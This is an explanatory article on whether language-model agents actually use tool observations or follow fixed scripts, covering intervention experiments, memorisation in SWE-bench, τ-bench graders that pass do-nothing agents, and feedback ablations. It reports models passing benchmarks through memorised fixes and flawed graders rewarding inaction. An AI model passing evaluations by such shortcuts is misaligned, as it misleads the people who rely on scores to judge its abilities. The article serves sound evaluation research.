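# Whether language model agents use their observations or follow fixed scripts

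## What it means for an agent to use an observation

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task one step at a time. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the result, which is called an observation. An observation can be a file listing, an error message, a web page or an image. The model then chooses its next action.

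In several experiments published in 2026, language model agents received information that should have changed what they did next, but they often continued as before. These results give reasons to doubt that agents choose each action based on the result of their last one. How serious this is depends on what "using an observation" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

### The agent loop

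Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. In the first turn, the model requests a run of the test suite, and the scaffold returns a log showing that one test expected a timeout of 30 seconds and got 60. In the second turn, the model opens the settings file, which contains the line `TIMEOUT = 60`. In the third, it changes 60 to 30 and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it replies to the user in text without calling a tool, and the loop ends. The AI company Anthropic gives a similar example in the documentation for its agent software, with three turns of tool calls followed by one of text.

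The model retains nothing between calls, as Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, so the scaffold sends it the whole history each time. The prompt therefore grows during the run until it approaches the limit on how much text the model can handle in one call. OpenAI describes this problem for its own coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. In the loop set out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a tool failure reaches the model only as text inside that history. Nothing in this setup forces the model to give an error message more weight than a routine file listing, or to give either of them any weight.

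The loop is easy to put in symbols. In the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), x is the task, aᵢ the action at step i and oᵢ the observation that follows it. After t steps the history is

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ))

and the agent draws its next action from a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, τₜ).

When the run ends, the complete list of actions and observations is the trajectory.

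Many current agents descend from the design in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompts a language model with a few worked examples in which written "thoughts" alternate with actions. A thought only adds text to the history, without changing the environment or returning an observation. Its purpose is to pick out what matters in the last observation, track progress, handle exceptions and adjust the plan. In an example from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, an agent without thoughts failed to register that a sink basin held no pepper shaker and kept issuing impossible commands. With thoughts, and only one or two examples in the prompt, the model's success rate in the game was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

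That result is weaker evidence of responsiveness than it looks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) objects that *ReAct*'s household examples came from the same class of problem as the test tasks. The classes also share enough structure to allow very similar sequences of actions. An agent could therefore do fairly well on the test tasks by copying the example and changing the names of the objects.

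### Open-loop and closed-loop behaviour

Engineers call a system closed-loop if what it measures affects what it does next, as with a thermostat, and open-loop if it runs the same course whatever happens, as with a toaster on a timer. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the settings in which researchers train and test agents, applies this distinction to agents' policies. In an open-loop policy, π(aₜ | o₀), every action aₜ depends only on the first observation, o₀, whereas in a closed-loop policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), each action depends on the history up to that point, hₜ.

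Some agents are open-loop by construction, since they write out a full plan first and never revisit it. The coding agent above receives every observation, so on paper it is closed-loop. Its behaviour could be open-loop all the same. The formula allows the next action to depend on the observations without requiring it to. An agent follows an open-loop script if swapping the observations leaves its choices unchanged, that is, if

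π( · | x, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)) = π( · | x, (a₁, o′₁), …, (aₜ, o′ₜ))

for any alternative observations o′.

This is a limiting case, and probably no useful agent fits it for a whole run, because even copying one line number out of a search result makes an action depend on an observation. Observation dependence comes in degrees and can differ from one step to the next. Low dependence is not always a fault. A good agent would still have written 30 if the settings file had contained 45 instead of 60, but it would have changed the repair if the test log had shown that 20 was required.

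### Four senses of "use"

The least demanding sense is **fetching an expected value**, where the observation fills an empty slot in the agent's plan. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund and then notifies the customer. The refund tool returns an identifier, R42, and the notification must include that exact identifier. Agents seem to be good at this. The team tested ten combinations of model and scaffold on tasks that called for a single action with real consequences. In nine of the ten, agents that acted after gathering all the required evidence succeeded 93 to 100% of the time. But in 37 to 67% of the runs in which an agent tried to act, it did so before the evidence was complete.

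**Reacting to an error** requires more, because the right reaction depends on what went wrong. After a timeout, it may be worth trying again. In the example from *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the agent cannot fix a permission denial, so it should stop calling the tool and tell the user. Still, error messages are easy to notice, and an agent that follows a fixed rule such as "on failure, retry" can appear to understand them.

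**Revising the plan** means changing the sequence of steps because of something the plan had no slot for. Yao and colleagues illustrate it with a cook who finds there is no salt and uses soy sauce instead. The coding agent would need to revise its plan if it opened the project folder and found a finished repair already there. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that current agents use the environment to fetch what they expect but not to change strategy. The paper calls such agents "open-loop sequence generators". That term describes the plan well enough, but taken strictly it is too strong, because an agent that fills slots does depend on its observations.

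An agent can also use an observation to **revise a belief**, meaning its estimate of the state of its environment. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that observes a knife on the table, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and starts searching. A *ReAct*-style agent keeps no separate record of its beliefs, and the model has to infer the state of the world from the history each time, so the researchers had to find a way to extract those beliefs.

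The researchers added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key is in the box, and measured the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". They then subtracted the difference they got with an empty history, to remove any bias from the question's wording. They applied this probe to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. Before the action that led to the observation, the agents leaned towards neither answer. After the action, but before its result arrived, they held a strong and wrong belief. The result moved that belief slightly towards the truth, but it remained wrong. When the researchers appended a correct description of the environment to the history, the beliefs became correct and the success rate rose.

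Because the team picked cases where neglect had already happened, the probe helps explain the failure but doesn't measure how common it is. The appended description may also have worked partly as a reminder.

An agent can manage the first kind of use and fail at the last. Lin and colleagues tested three of their model and scaffold combinations on 43 single-action tasks with one decisive record made unavailable. Without the record, the agents acted less often by 37 to 45 percentage points, so it did influence them, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of the runs. Of the 66 runs in which they acted, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied the record, though Lin and colleagues warn that some of those calls may have come after the action.

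### Why a successful run cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that a run alone cannot establish that an agent used what it read, even if the agent opened the right files, ran a sensible analysis and gave the correct answer. In their setting, the agent gets a question with a supplied body of data, E, which it can access only through its observations. The model also has prior knowledge, which is everything it learned in training and can use without looking at the data.

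A single run contains no information about whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence, because that is a fact about what the agent would have answered given other evidence. For any trajectory and answer that an agent produces on E, we can imagine a second agent that produces the same ones but responds differently when the data is altered to support a new answer. One agent switches to the new answer and the other keeps the old one, so only the agent that switches has an answer that follows the evidence. A grader who sees only the original run has the same material for both agents and must give them the same mark.

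One can object that the second agent is sometimes implausible. If an agent ends a run by pasting in a random forty-character key that exists in only one file, it must have read the file, because it could not have known the key beforehand. The second agent is plausible when a model could have reached the answer by recall, by guessing or by ruling out the alternatives, as with questions drawn from published studies. Zhang and Li saw this happen when an agent reported that a gene was missing from its dataset and then gave that gene as its answer, which the benchmark marked correct.

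Two agents can get the same benchmark score when only one of them uses its observations. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, each task depends on a setting in a file, and the setting has its default value in 90 of them. Agent A never opens the file, assumes the default and scores 90. Agent B always opens the file but makes a later mistake in 10 tasks, so it also scores 90. If an experimenter then puts a new, non-default value in every file and changes nothing else, Agent A scores 0 and Agent B still scores about 90.

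Suppose an agent reads the setting in only a fraction r of tasks, assumes the default in the rest, and makes no other mistakes. It scores 90 + 10r on the original tasks and 100r on the altered ones. With r = 0.5, it scores 95 on the original tasks and 50 on the altered ones. An agent that always reads the setting scores only 10 points higher on the original tasks than one that never does.

Reading a trajectory more closely gives only limited evidence of whether the agent used an observation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their records establish what information an agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on. Park and colleagues counted a line of tool output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it. By that measure, agents used 27% of the output and never referred again to 36% of individual outputs. The measure suits their aim of cutting costs, but it can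 overstate or understate how much an agent depends on its observations. An agent may repeat a file name that it already had from the task description, or it may end a run because a log reads "all tests passed" without ever quoting the log.

Averages over many runs have a similar weakness. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents with tools that returned faults, and agents recovered 55.6% of the time when they treated the faulty result as a problem and 55.7% of the time when they did not. This is partly because the paper counted a run as recovered if the environment ended in the right state, and a wrong value that an agent only reads may spoil its report without changing that state. Agents that noticed the fault did recover more often when the analysis compared runs with similar faults, but this association weakened when the analysis also held the model fixed.

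### Ways of intervening

The way out is to change what the agent observes and run it again. Experimenters have done so in six main ways.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Takes away a tool, a file or a record | How much the agent gains from having the feedback at all | Whether a given answer came from the feedback, since prior knowledge can fill the gap |
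| Blank | Lets the call go through but returns something empty, such as a black image | Whether the content matters, apart from the call | Whether the agent is missing the information or reacting to an odd-looking result |
| Corrupt | Returns wrong, random or irrelevant results throughout the run | The total effect of bad feedback | How much of that effect is lost evidence and how much is wasted retries |
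| Swap | Replaces one observation and keeps everything before it fixed | The immediate effect of that observation's content | What the observation would have changed later in the run |
| Reverse | Edits the evidence so that it supports a different, known answer | Whether the answer follows the evidence | Whether an agent that keeps its answer overlooked the evidence or distrusted it |
| Plant | Adds useful information that the agent has no reason to expect | Whether a surprise changes the plan | How well the agent uses information it went looking for |

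Removing the observation is the simplest test and often the least sensitive. In the example of the 100 tasks, an agent that always read the settings file correctly would score 100. Without the file, it could use the default and still score 90, so removing the file would lower the score by only ten points even if the agent relied on it completely.

A second problem with removing a tool is that it eliminates two possible effects on the answer at once. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish these effects in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, a study of models that zoom in on parts of an image. The answer can be affected by the content of the returned image or by the call itself, since asking for a closer look may make a model more confident in its first guess, whatever image comes back. Swapping one returned image for another, after an identical history and call, holds the effect of the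 call constant, so any difference in the model's preferred answer must come from the content. A finding of no difference still needs careful interpretation, because a model that was already sure of its answer is unlikely to change its preference much.

Corruption causes the largest drops in performance, and these are the hardest to interpret. Some of the models in that study detected that the returned image did not match their request and repeated the request until they reached the limit on calls. Their scores fell sharply partly because they responded to their observations, whereas the score of an agent that ignored its observations would not have fallen.

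The choice of replacement also matters. *VisualNeedle (2026)*, a test of visual search in crowded scenes, uses all-black images as its main intervention. It also tries blurred images and random crops, and models given random crops scored higher than they did with no tools. Because a random crop can contain the target by chance, the paper adds a version that excludes it.

Reversal gives the clearest result, because the experimenter knows in advance what the right response is. It also needs a control, because agents choose their actions partly at random and two runs on the same data can end differently. Zhang and Li therefore add a harmless edit, such as shuffling the order of the rows, and check that it changes answers no more often than a plain rerun does. Reversal cannot distinguish an agent that ignores the data from one that reasonably doubts it. A biologist given data that contradicted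 a textbook fact might suspect the data, and an agent that sticks to its answer could in principle be doing the same. Planting has a similar problem, since an agent might avoid a file labelled as the solution because it looks like a trap. In both cases the experimenter has to check the agent's written reasoning for any mention of suspicion.

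## Benchmarks that can be passed without looking

Developers usually judge agents by benchmark scores from runs without any of these interventions, so an agent can score well without using its observations. Similarly, if every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, an image classifier may learn to detect grass instead of cows, and it will keep scoring well until someone tests it on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Researchers use the term **shortcut learning** for cases where a model learns a rule that scores well on a test but bypasses what the test was meant to measure.

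An agent passes a task blind if it succeeds without using the evidence the task was built around, which is often an observation. It may remember the answer, or the task may be so similar to its training that a routine it learned there still works. A flawed grader can also pass an agent that does nothing, which inflates the score without depending on anything the agent learned.

Benchmarks that can be passed without looking lack what Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call task validity, which means that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability being tested. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they found problems with task validity in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked.

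### Remembering the repository

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports, or issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and hidden tests check the change it makes. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened, and it became a standard measure of coding agents. The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may well have seen both in training.

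*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text, with no access to the code, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file changed in the real repair. The models got 60 to 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks right, even though the projects contain about 760 Python files on average.

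Some issues give the path away, so the team also scored the models on issues that contained no file path or import statement. As further controls, it used other SWE-bench tasks, newer issues from three of the same projects, and issues from pandas and PyTorch, two popular projects outside the benchmark. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored as follows:

| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues with no path in the text |
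|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| pandas and PyTorch | 52% | 46% |

These values come from the paper's charts. The paper's text gives a higher range for the newer issues, but the order is the same.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular tasks and also know the benchmark's projects unusually well. Some of the gap probably arises because the engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified removed tasks with vague descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. But o3 still scores ten points lower on the newer issues than on the other SWE-bench tasks, a comparison that avoids most of that problem. The 52% on pandas and PyTorch suggests that a model can often guess a path just from knowing how a project names its files, as an experienced contributor could.

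Repairing a bug takes more than naming the file, so in a second test the researchers deleted the function that needed fixing and asked models to rewrite it from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output also appeared in the real fix. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 35% on Verified tasks and about 18% on newer issues from the same projects.

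OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives bad tests as one of two related reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name or a feature that the issue never mentioned.

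The second reason is memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. An agent that relied only on the task description and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name, so the faulty test favoured agents that remembered later versions of Django.

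OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text and fix of another task when the prompt identified it only by its ID. GPT-5 could see the real fixes and so could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check for that. The exercise showed that all three models had memorised some tasks, but not what share of them. A model that can recite a fix when pressed also may not use it during an ordinary run.

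### Graders that accept inaction

τ-bench, from the AI company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a company policy. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, checks that certain text appears in the agent's replies.

Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the policy forbids it. The right response is to check the booking, refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves it unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

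This also distorts measures of reliability. τ-bench reports how often an agent passes the same task in all k attempts, which normally falls as k rises. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k, so it would look extremely dependable.

An agent can also pass some text checks by dumping the whole database into its reply, because the required text comes word for word from the database in a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. Together with the tasks that a do-nothing agent already passes, this gives the dumping agent 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. In WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, some questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply as correct.

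Sierra and Amazon researchers have repaired some of τ-bench's faults. Sierra corrected the simulated customers in the benchmark's second version (*Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*). Amazon researchers then corrected wrong answer keys (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*). In *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra says it has adopted fixes from outside audits, including Amazon's, and tightened its grading criteria.

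Correcting an answer key can make a task easier for an idle agent to pass. In one airline task, the old key told the agent to look up a customer and issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. Company policy allows a certificate only after a change or cancellation, and this customer wanted neither, so Cuadron and colleagues removed the certificate from the key and kept the look-up. An idle agent would have failed the database check under the old key but passes under the new one, because a look-up doesn't change the database.

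According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release still grades airline tasks by the final database and the required text. For most retail tasks, it adds a language-model judge that checks statements about the run, but only 40 of the 114 tasks contain any statements to check. A do-nothing agent should therefore still pass any airline task that requires no database change and no particular text. The share of such tasks may no longer be 38%, because the release also changed some tasks.

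*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run satisfies only 5 of the 115 tasks in the original retail set. For the airline tasks, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page offers a cleaned set that keeps 26 of the original 50. Its reasons for removing tasks include wrong keys, vague descriptions and dates in the past. These are good reasons, but the removals don't address impossible requests with correct keys.

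### Tasks that repeat their training

A task can also be so predictable that the agent hardly needs to look. Researchers in visual navigation were testing for this by 2019. They trained agents without camera images, and these blind baselines still did better than chance because the routes followed regular patterns.

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for models that control robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. Models that score above 90% could be replaying a motion they learned in training.

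In one task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for where it usually stood and grasped at the air. They also replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the robot made almost the same movements as before.

The team then moved the target object by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and pi0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units. The success rate of pi0.5, the newest of the three models, did not fall to zero until about 0.4.

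A falling success rate is weak evidence by itself that a robot ignores what it sees, because the robot might see the bottle in its new place and lack the skill to reach it. The grasp at empty air is stronger evidence, but Zhou and colleagues present it as an example and don't count how often it happened. The "xxx" result is about language, and a robot that has only ever had one job in a given scene can ignore the instruction and still do the job. These models also learned by imitating demonstrations of a narrow set of tasks, so we can infer little from their failures about a general language model working in a terminal.

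*Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still reports results on the original LIBERO, averaging 97.6%, 1.1 points ahead of an earlier system. If replaying a motion can score more than 90%, a lead that small can't show which model uses its camera better.

*CogArena* (2026) tests agents that work on a screen by having them take part in interactive behavioural experiments. It includes a blind baseline, a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script finished all 100 of its sessions, with an average overall score of 31.31. In its first runs, it passed several checks too easily, so the developers tightened, replaced or dropped them. After these changes, the script passed each remaining check in fewer than half of its sessions.

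A random script gives only a lower bound on what an agent could score without using its observations. A language model that can't see the screen could still read the instructions and guess what people usually do in such an experiment, much as a model can answer some biology questions without opening the data. The same model with its observations withheld is therefore a stronger baseline.

### Whether the agent really passed blind

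An agent that passes a task may have used its observations even if the task can be passed without them. Suppose an agent passes 75 of 100 tasks normally and 60 with its observations withheld. Leaving luck aside, at least 15 of the 75 successes needed the observations. These results don't show whether the agent used its observations in the other 60, since an agent that could have guessed the right file may still have opened it, read the code and found the bug there.

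On τ-bench, the GPT-4o agent scored below the do-nothing agent, so it must have failed some tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. It was making changes it should not have made, so its score did not come from doing nothing.

Trajectories are ambiguous too. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. GPT-5 may have relied on memory in these tasks, although it did still open a file. Opening only one file could equally be the result of clear bug reports, since more than 80% of the tasks need changes to only one file.

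A model may need to look at the code even when it has memorised the fix. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, notes that a model that gets the bug's location wrong will put its memorised patch in the wrong place.

Here too, settling the question requires changing what the agent sees. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) does this for the step of finding the faulty file. When aliases replaced the real file paths, one small model's accuracy fell from 62% to 42%. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the same for whole repairs in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first probed their models' memory and found clear signs of leaked information for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For more than 18%, a model could recall details of the actual patch or tests.

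They then disguised the projects with software that renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The software translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. It also reworded the issue, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing its behavior. The bug and the tests stayed the same.

| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, disguised | Change in number of actions |
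|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | +62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | +81% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its drop was the largest. For the two models whose actions the team categorized, exploring the project accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one to arrive at the same patch.

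Familiarity had let these agents explore much less, and some of their successes depended on it, though most did not. DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved about nine tasks for every ten it had solved before, by exploring more. An agent that simply recited a stored answer would be unlikely to do this.

The disguise could make the tasks harder even for a model that doesn't remember them, since good names help a reader understand code and `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a database query. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. With so few solved tasks and only one model, the check could have missed a modest effect. The reworded issue also still describes the same bug, so a model may recognise it and recall the fix despite the new names. The drop could therefore overstate or understate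 the role of memory.

### Designs that close the gaps

The simplest defence against memorisation is to use tasks written after the model was trained. Each new model then needs new tasks, and the model may still be familiar with the project, as o3's 59% on newer issues suggests. Disguising the project reduces that familiarity, and the disguise can be different for every run. Privately written tasks avoid both problems if they stay private.

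Newer benchmarks can also contain faulty tasks. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation and no model that could reproduce a whole fix word for word. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some of the faulty tests checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass.

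To avoid rewarding inaction, the grader needs evidence that only a working agent would produce. It could require the agent to look up the booking and give the customer the correct reason for the refusal. It could also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as the same request with a refundable ticket, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that does nothing would then score zero. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that developers publish the score of a trivial agent, which takes almost no effort and would have exposed the airline problem immediately.

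To prevent agents from passing predictable tasks without looking, a test has to vary something that changes the correct action, as LIBERO-PRO does when it moves the bottle. Changing the background or lighting isn't enough, because the old motion still succeeds. Running the same model without its camera or screen input then shows how much of its score it can still get without that input.

Repairing a benchmark also changes what its scores mean. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, and in one of its tasks a broken setup left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. The pass rate on another task rose from 5% to 80% between the same two versions of the benchmark. Anyone comparing two agents has to check that both ran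 on the same release.

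## What happens when feedback is removed or reduced

An agent that depends on its observations should do worse when some of them are removed. How much worse depends on the task as well as the agent, because even a fixed script can succeed most of the time in a predictable environment.

### When a script is enough

Suppose a plan has n steps, and at each step there is a probability p that the result departs from what the plan expected. If the departures are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, a script that never looks at its results succeeds with probability

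(1 − p)ⁿ.

A payroll routine might make the same 20 calls every month, with a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each call. A fixed script would then succeed about 98% of the time. Repairing an unfamiliar program might take 50 steps, with a 2% chance of a surprise at each step, and a fixed script would succeed only about 36% of the time.

Now suppose an agent checks each result and repairs a fraction q of the departures. Its success rate is (1 − p(1 − q))ⁿ. With q = 0.9, the rate is 99.8% on the payroll task and about 90% on the repair task. Without feedback, it would fall by about 2 percentage points on the first task and 54 on the second, even though the agent repairs the same fraction of departures in both.

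Real tasks break these assumptions because many departures do no harm and surprises tend to cluster. For example, one missing package can make every later command fail. But the formula still explains why removing feedback from a predictable task is such an insensitive test of whether an agent uses its observations.

### Planning every call in advance

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-3.5 that chooses all its tool calls before it sees any result. The model first writes a list of calls, with a placeholder such as #E1 wherever a later call needs an earlier result. The scaffold then makes the calls and fills in the placeholders. Finally, the model reads the plan and all the results and writes an answer. The results can change the answer and the inputs to later calls, but they can't change which tools the agent uses or in what order.

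The team compared this design with a *ReAct*-style agent on six public sets of questions. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, mainly because it doesn't resend a growing history at every step. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 4.4 points, but the six results in its table average 2.6. By either figure, planning without seeing observations did not lower the agent's average accuracy.

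Much of this result is due to the choice of questions. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% without tools, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with *ReAct*, so it did best when it relied on its prior knowledge. GPT-3.5 also handled poor tool results badly. When one search tool failed, the *ReAct* agent often tried another, returned to the first when that failed too, and continued until it reached its token limit.

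Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the ReAct agent's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. Xu and colleagues take the smaller drop as evidence that ReWOO is more robust. But the same model scored 37.8% on these questions without tools, so both agents would have done much better by ignoring the empty results and answering from memory. Accuracy fell more for ReAct, whose next step depended more on what the tools returned.

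ReWOO fails when its plan relies on a wrong assumption about what a tool will return. For example, a plan might look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age from the result, which may not contain it. Planning ahead is also impractical when the agent has to search. Xu and colleagues give a task from the household game ALFWorld in which the agent must find a vase and put it in a safe, in a room with 26 other places to look. A planner that can't see the room has to list a visit to all of them, whereas an agent that looks as it goes can stop when it finds the vase. Plan-first designs suit tasks whose steps the planner can foresee, where they can also help defend against malicious text in tool results.

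### Predicting the next call

An agent can also keep the usual loop and skip only the decisions that seem obvious. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) looked for patterns in 6,014 tool calls from 322 runs of a *ReAct*-style agent in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. In 88.7% of cases, the agent looked around after moving to a new place. If the earlier calls were unknown, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous two calls reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four tools.

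These figures don't establish that the agent was ignoring its observations. Looking around is sensible in any new room, so an agent that used its observations would do it too. The calculation also covers only the name of the tool, so it would miss a case where two agents both open a file after listing a folder but choose different files because of what the listing contained.

AutoTool uses the patterns to save money. Before each call to the model, it scores the tools that have usually followed the last two, partly by how well each fits the agent's current reasoning. If the best score is high enough and the software can fill in the tool's inputs from earlier steps, it runs the tool without calling the model. This reduced calls to the model by 15 to 25% on average and tokens by 10 to 40%.

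Jia and Li tested two kinds of agent on three benchmarks and measured the share of each task's intermediate goals that the agents reached. This progress rate fell slightly in four of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, for example from 0.716 to 0.708 in ScienceWorld. The one large gain, from 0.394 to 0.531 in ALFWorld, came with a recovery routine that Jia and Li had added for repeated failures.

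AutoTool may predict at most 30% of the actions and never two in a row, so the model sees the result of each predicted call before it makes the next decision. The experiment therefore supports the view that many single steps are routine, but it does not show how long an agent could run on predicted actions alone.

### Hiding part of the result

A more direct test is to hide one result from an agent that would normally see it. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with a coding agent that had just received an error message from a command. The agent went straight to editing the code in all nine runs where the message stayed in its history. When the researchers hid the message, the agent ran another command in all nine runs and got the same error.

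The test is small and covers one kind of error, but the results with and without the error message did not overlap. The message determined the agent's next action. The agent also recovered the missing information with one extra command, so a comparison of final success rates could easily have found no effect. Removing an observation is a proper test of dependence only if the agent can't get the same information another way.

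Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite, deleting the agent's past reasoning while keeping its actions and observations. On a set of 80 tasks, the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Nearly all of the gain came from security and web tasks, and the coding score barely changed. If the agents had been following a detailed plan that existed only in their earlier reasoning, deleting it should have lowered their scores. However, they could still have worked out the same plan again at every step, because the task description remained in the prompt.

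*Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 directs a simulated human body through household chores, such as picking up a toy and throwing it into a basket. The agent writes a specification for each movement, including where a hand or foot should be at a given moment. A simulator plays the movement and returns images and a check of whether the whole task is complete. The agent can also request measurements, such as the distance between the hand and the toy. It then keeps the movement, tries again or goes back to an earlier point.

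The team removed parts of this feedback on 20 tasks:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Tries per task |
|---|---|---|
| Images, completion check and measurements | 95% | 14.8 |
| Images and completion check | 85% | 22.7 |
| Images and measurements | 85% | 19.8 |
| Images only | 70% | 21.6 |
| All feedback, but no chance to redo a movement | 75% | 13.2 |
| No feedback, with every movement written in advance | 0% | 4.2 |

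Without measurements, the agent completed only two fewer tasks, but it needed about 50% more tries and the body bumped into things almost twice as often. An image can show that the hand missed the toy but not by how much, so the agent had to correct its aim by trial and error. As with the hidden error message, it made up for most of the missing information with extra work. The researchers ran each task once, so a difference of two tasks could be due to chance.

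The script in the last row, which could neither see its results nor try again, failed every time. The agent in the row above could see each result but could not try again, and it still completed 15 of the 20 tasks. This suggests that the script failed mostly because it could not adjust later movements to the results of earlier ones. The results differ from ReWOO's because of the environment. A simulated body never follows its instructions exactly, and each movement starts where the last one ended, so p is large at every step.

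The completion check lets the agent keep trying until it gets a correct answer, which can raise the success rate even if the agent learns little from each failure. On the full set of 75 tasks, though, the agent completed 86.7% without the check and 98.7% with it.

### When feedback tells the agent little

Step-by-step feedback made much less difference in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 102 of these puzzles with three minutes for each. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and a checker accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the model started again from scratch without being told what had gone wrong. In the other version, it made one move at a time, saw the new position after each move and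 could reset the puzzle.

The model solved 65 puzzles (63.7%) when it gave complete plans and 68 (66.7%) when it gave one move at a time, which used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each puzzle once, so the three-puzzle difference may be due to chance.

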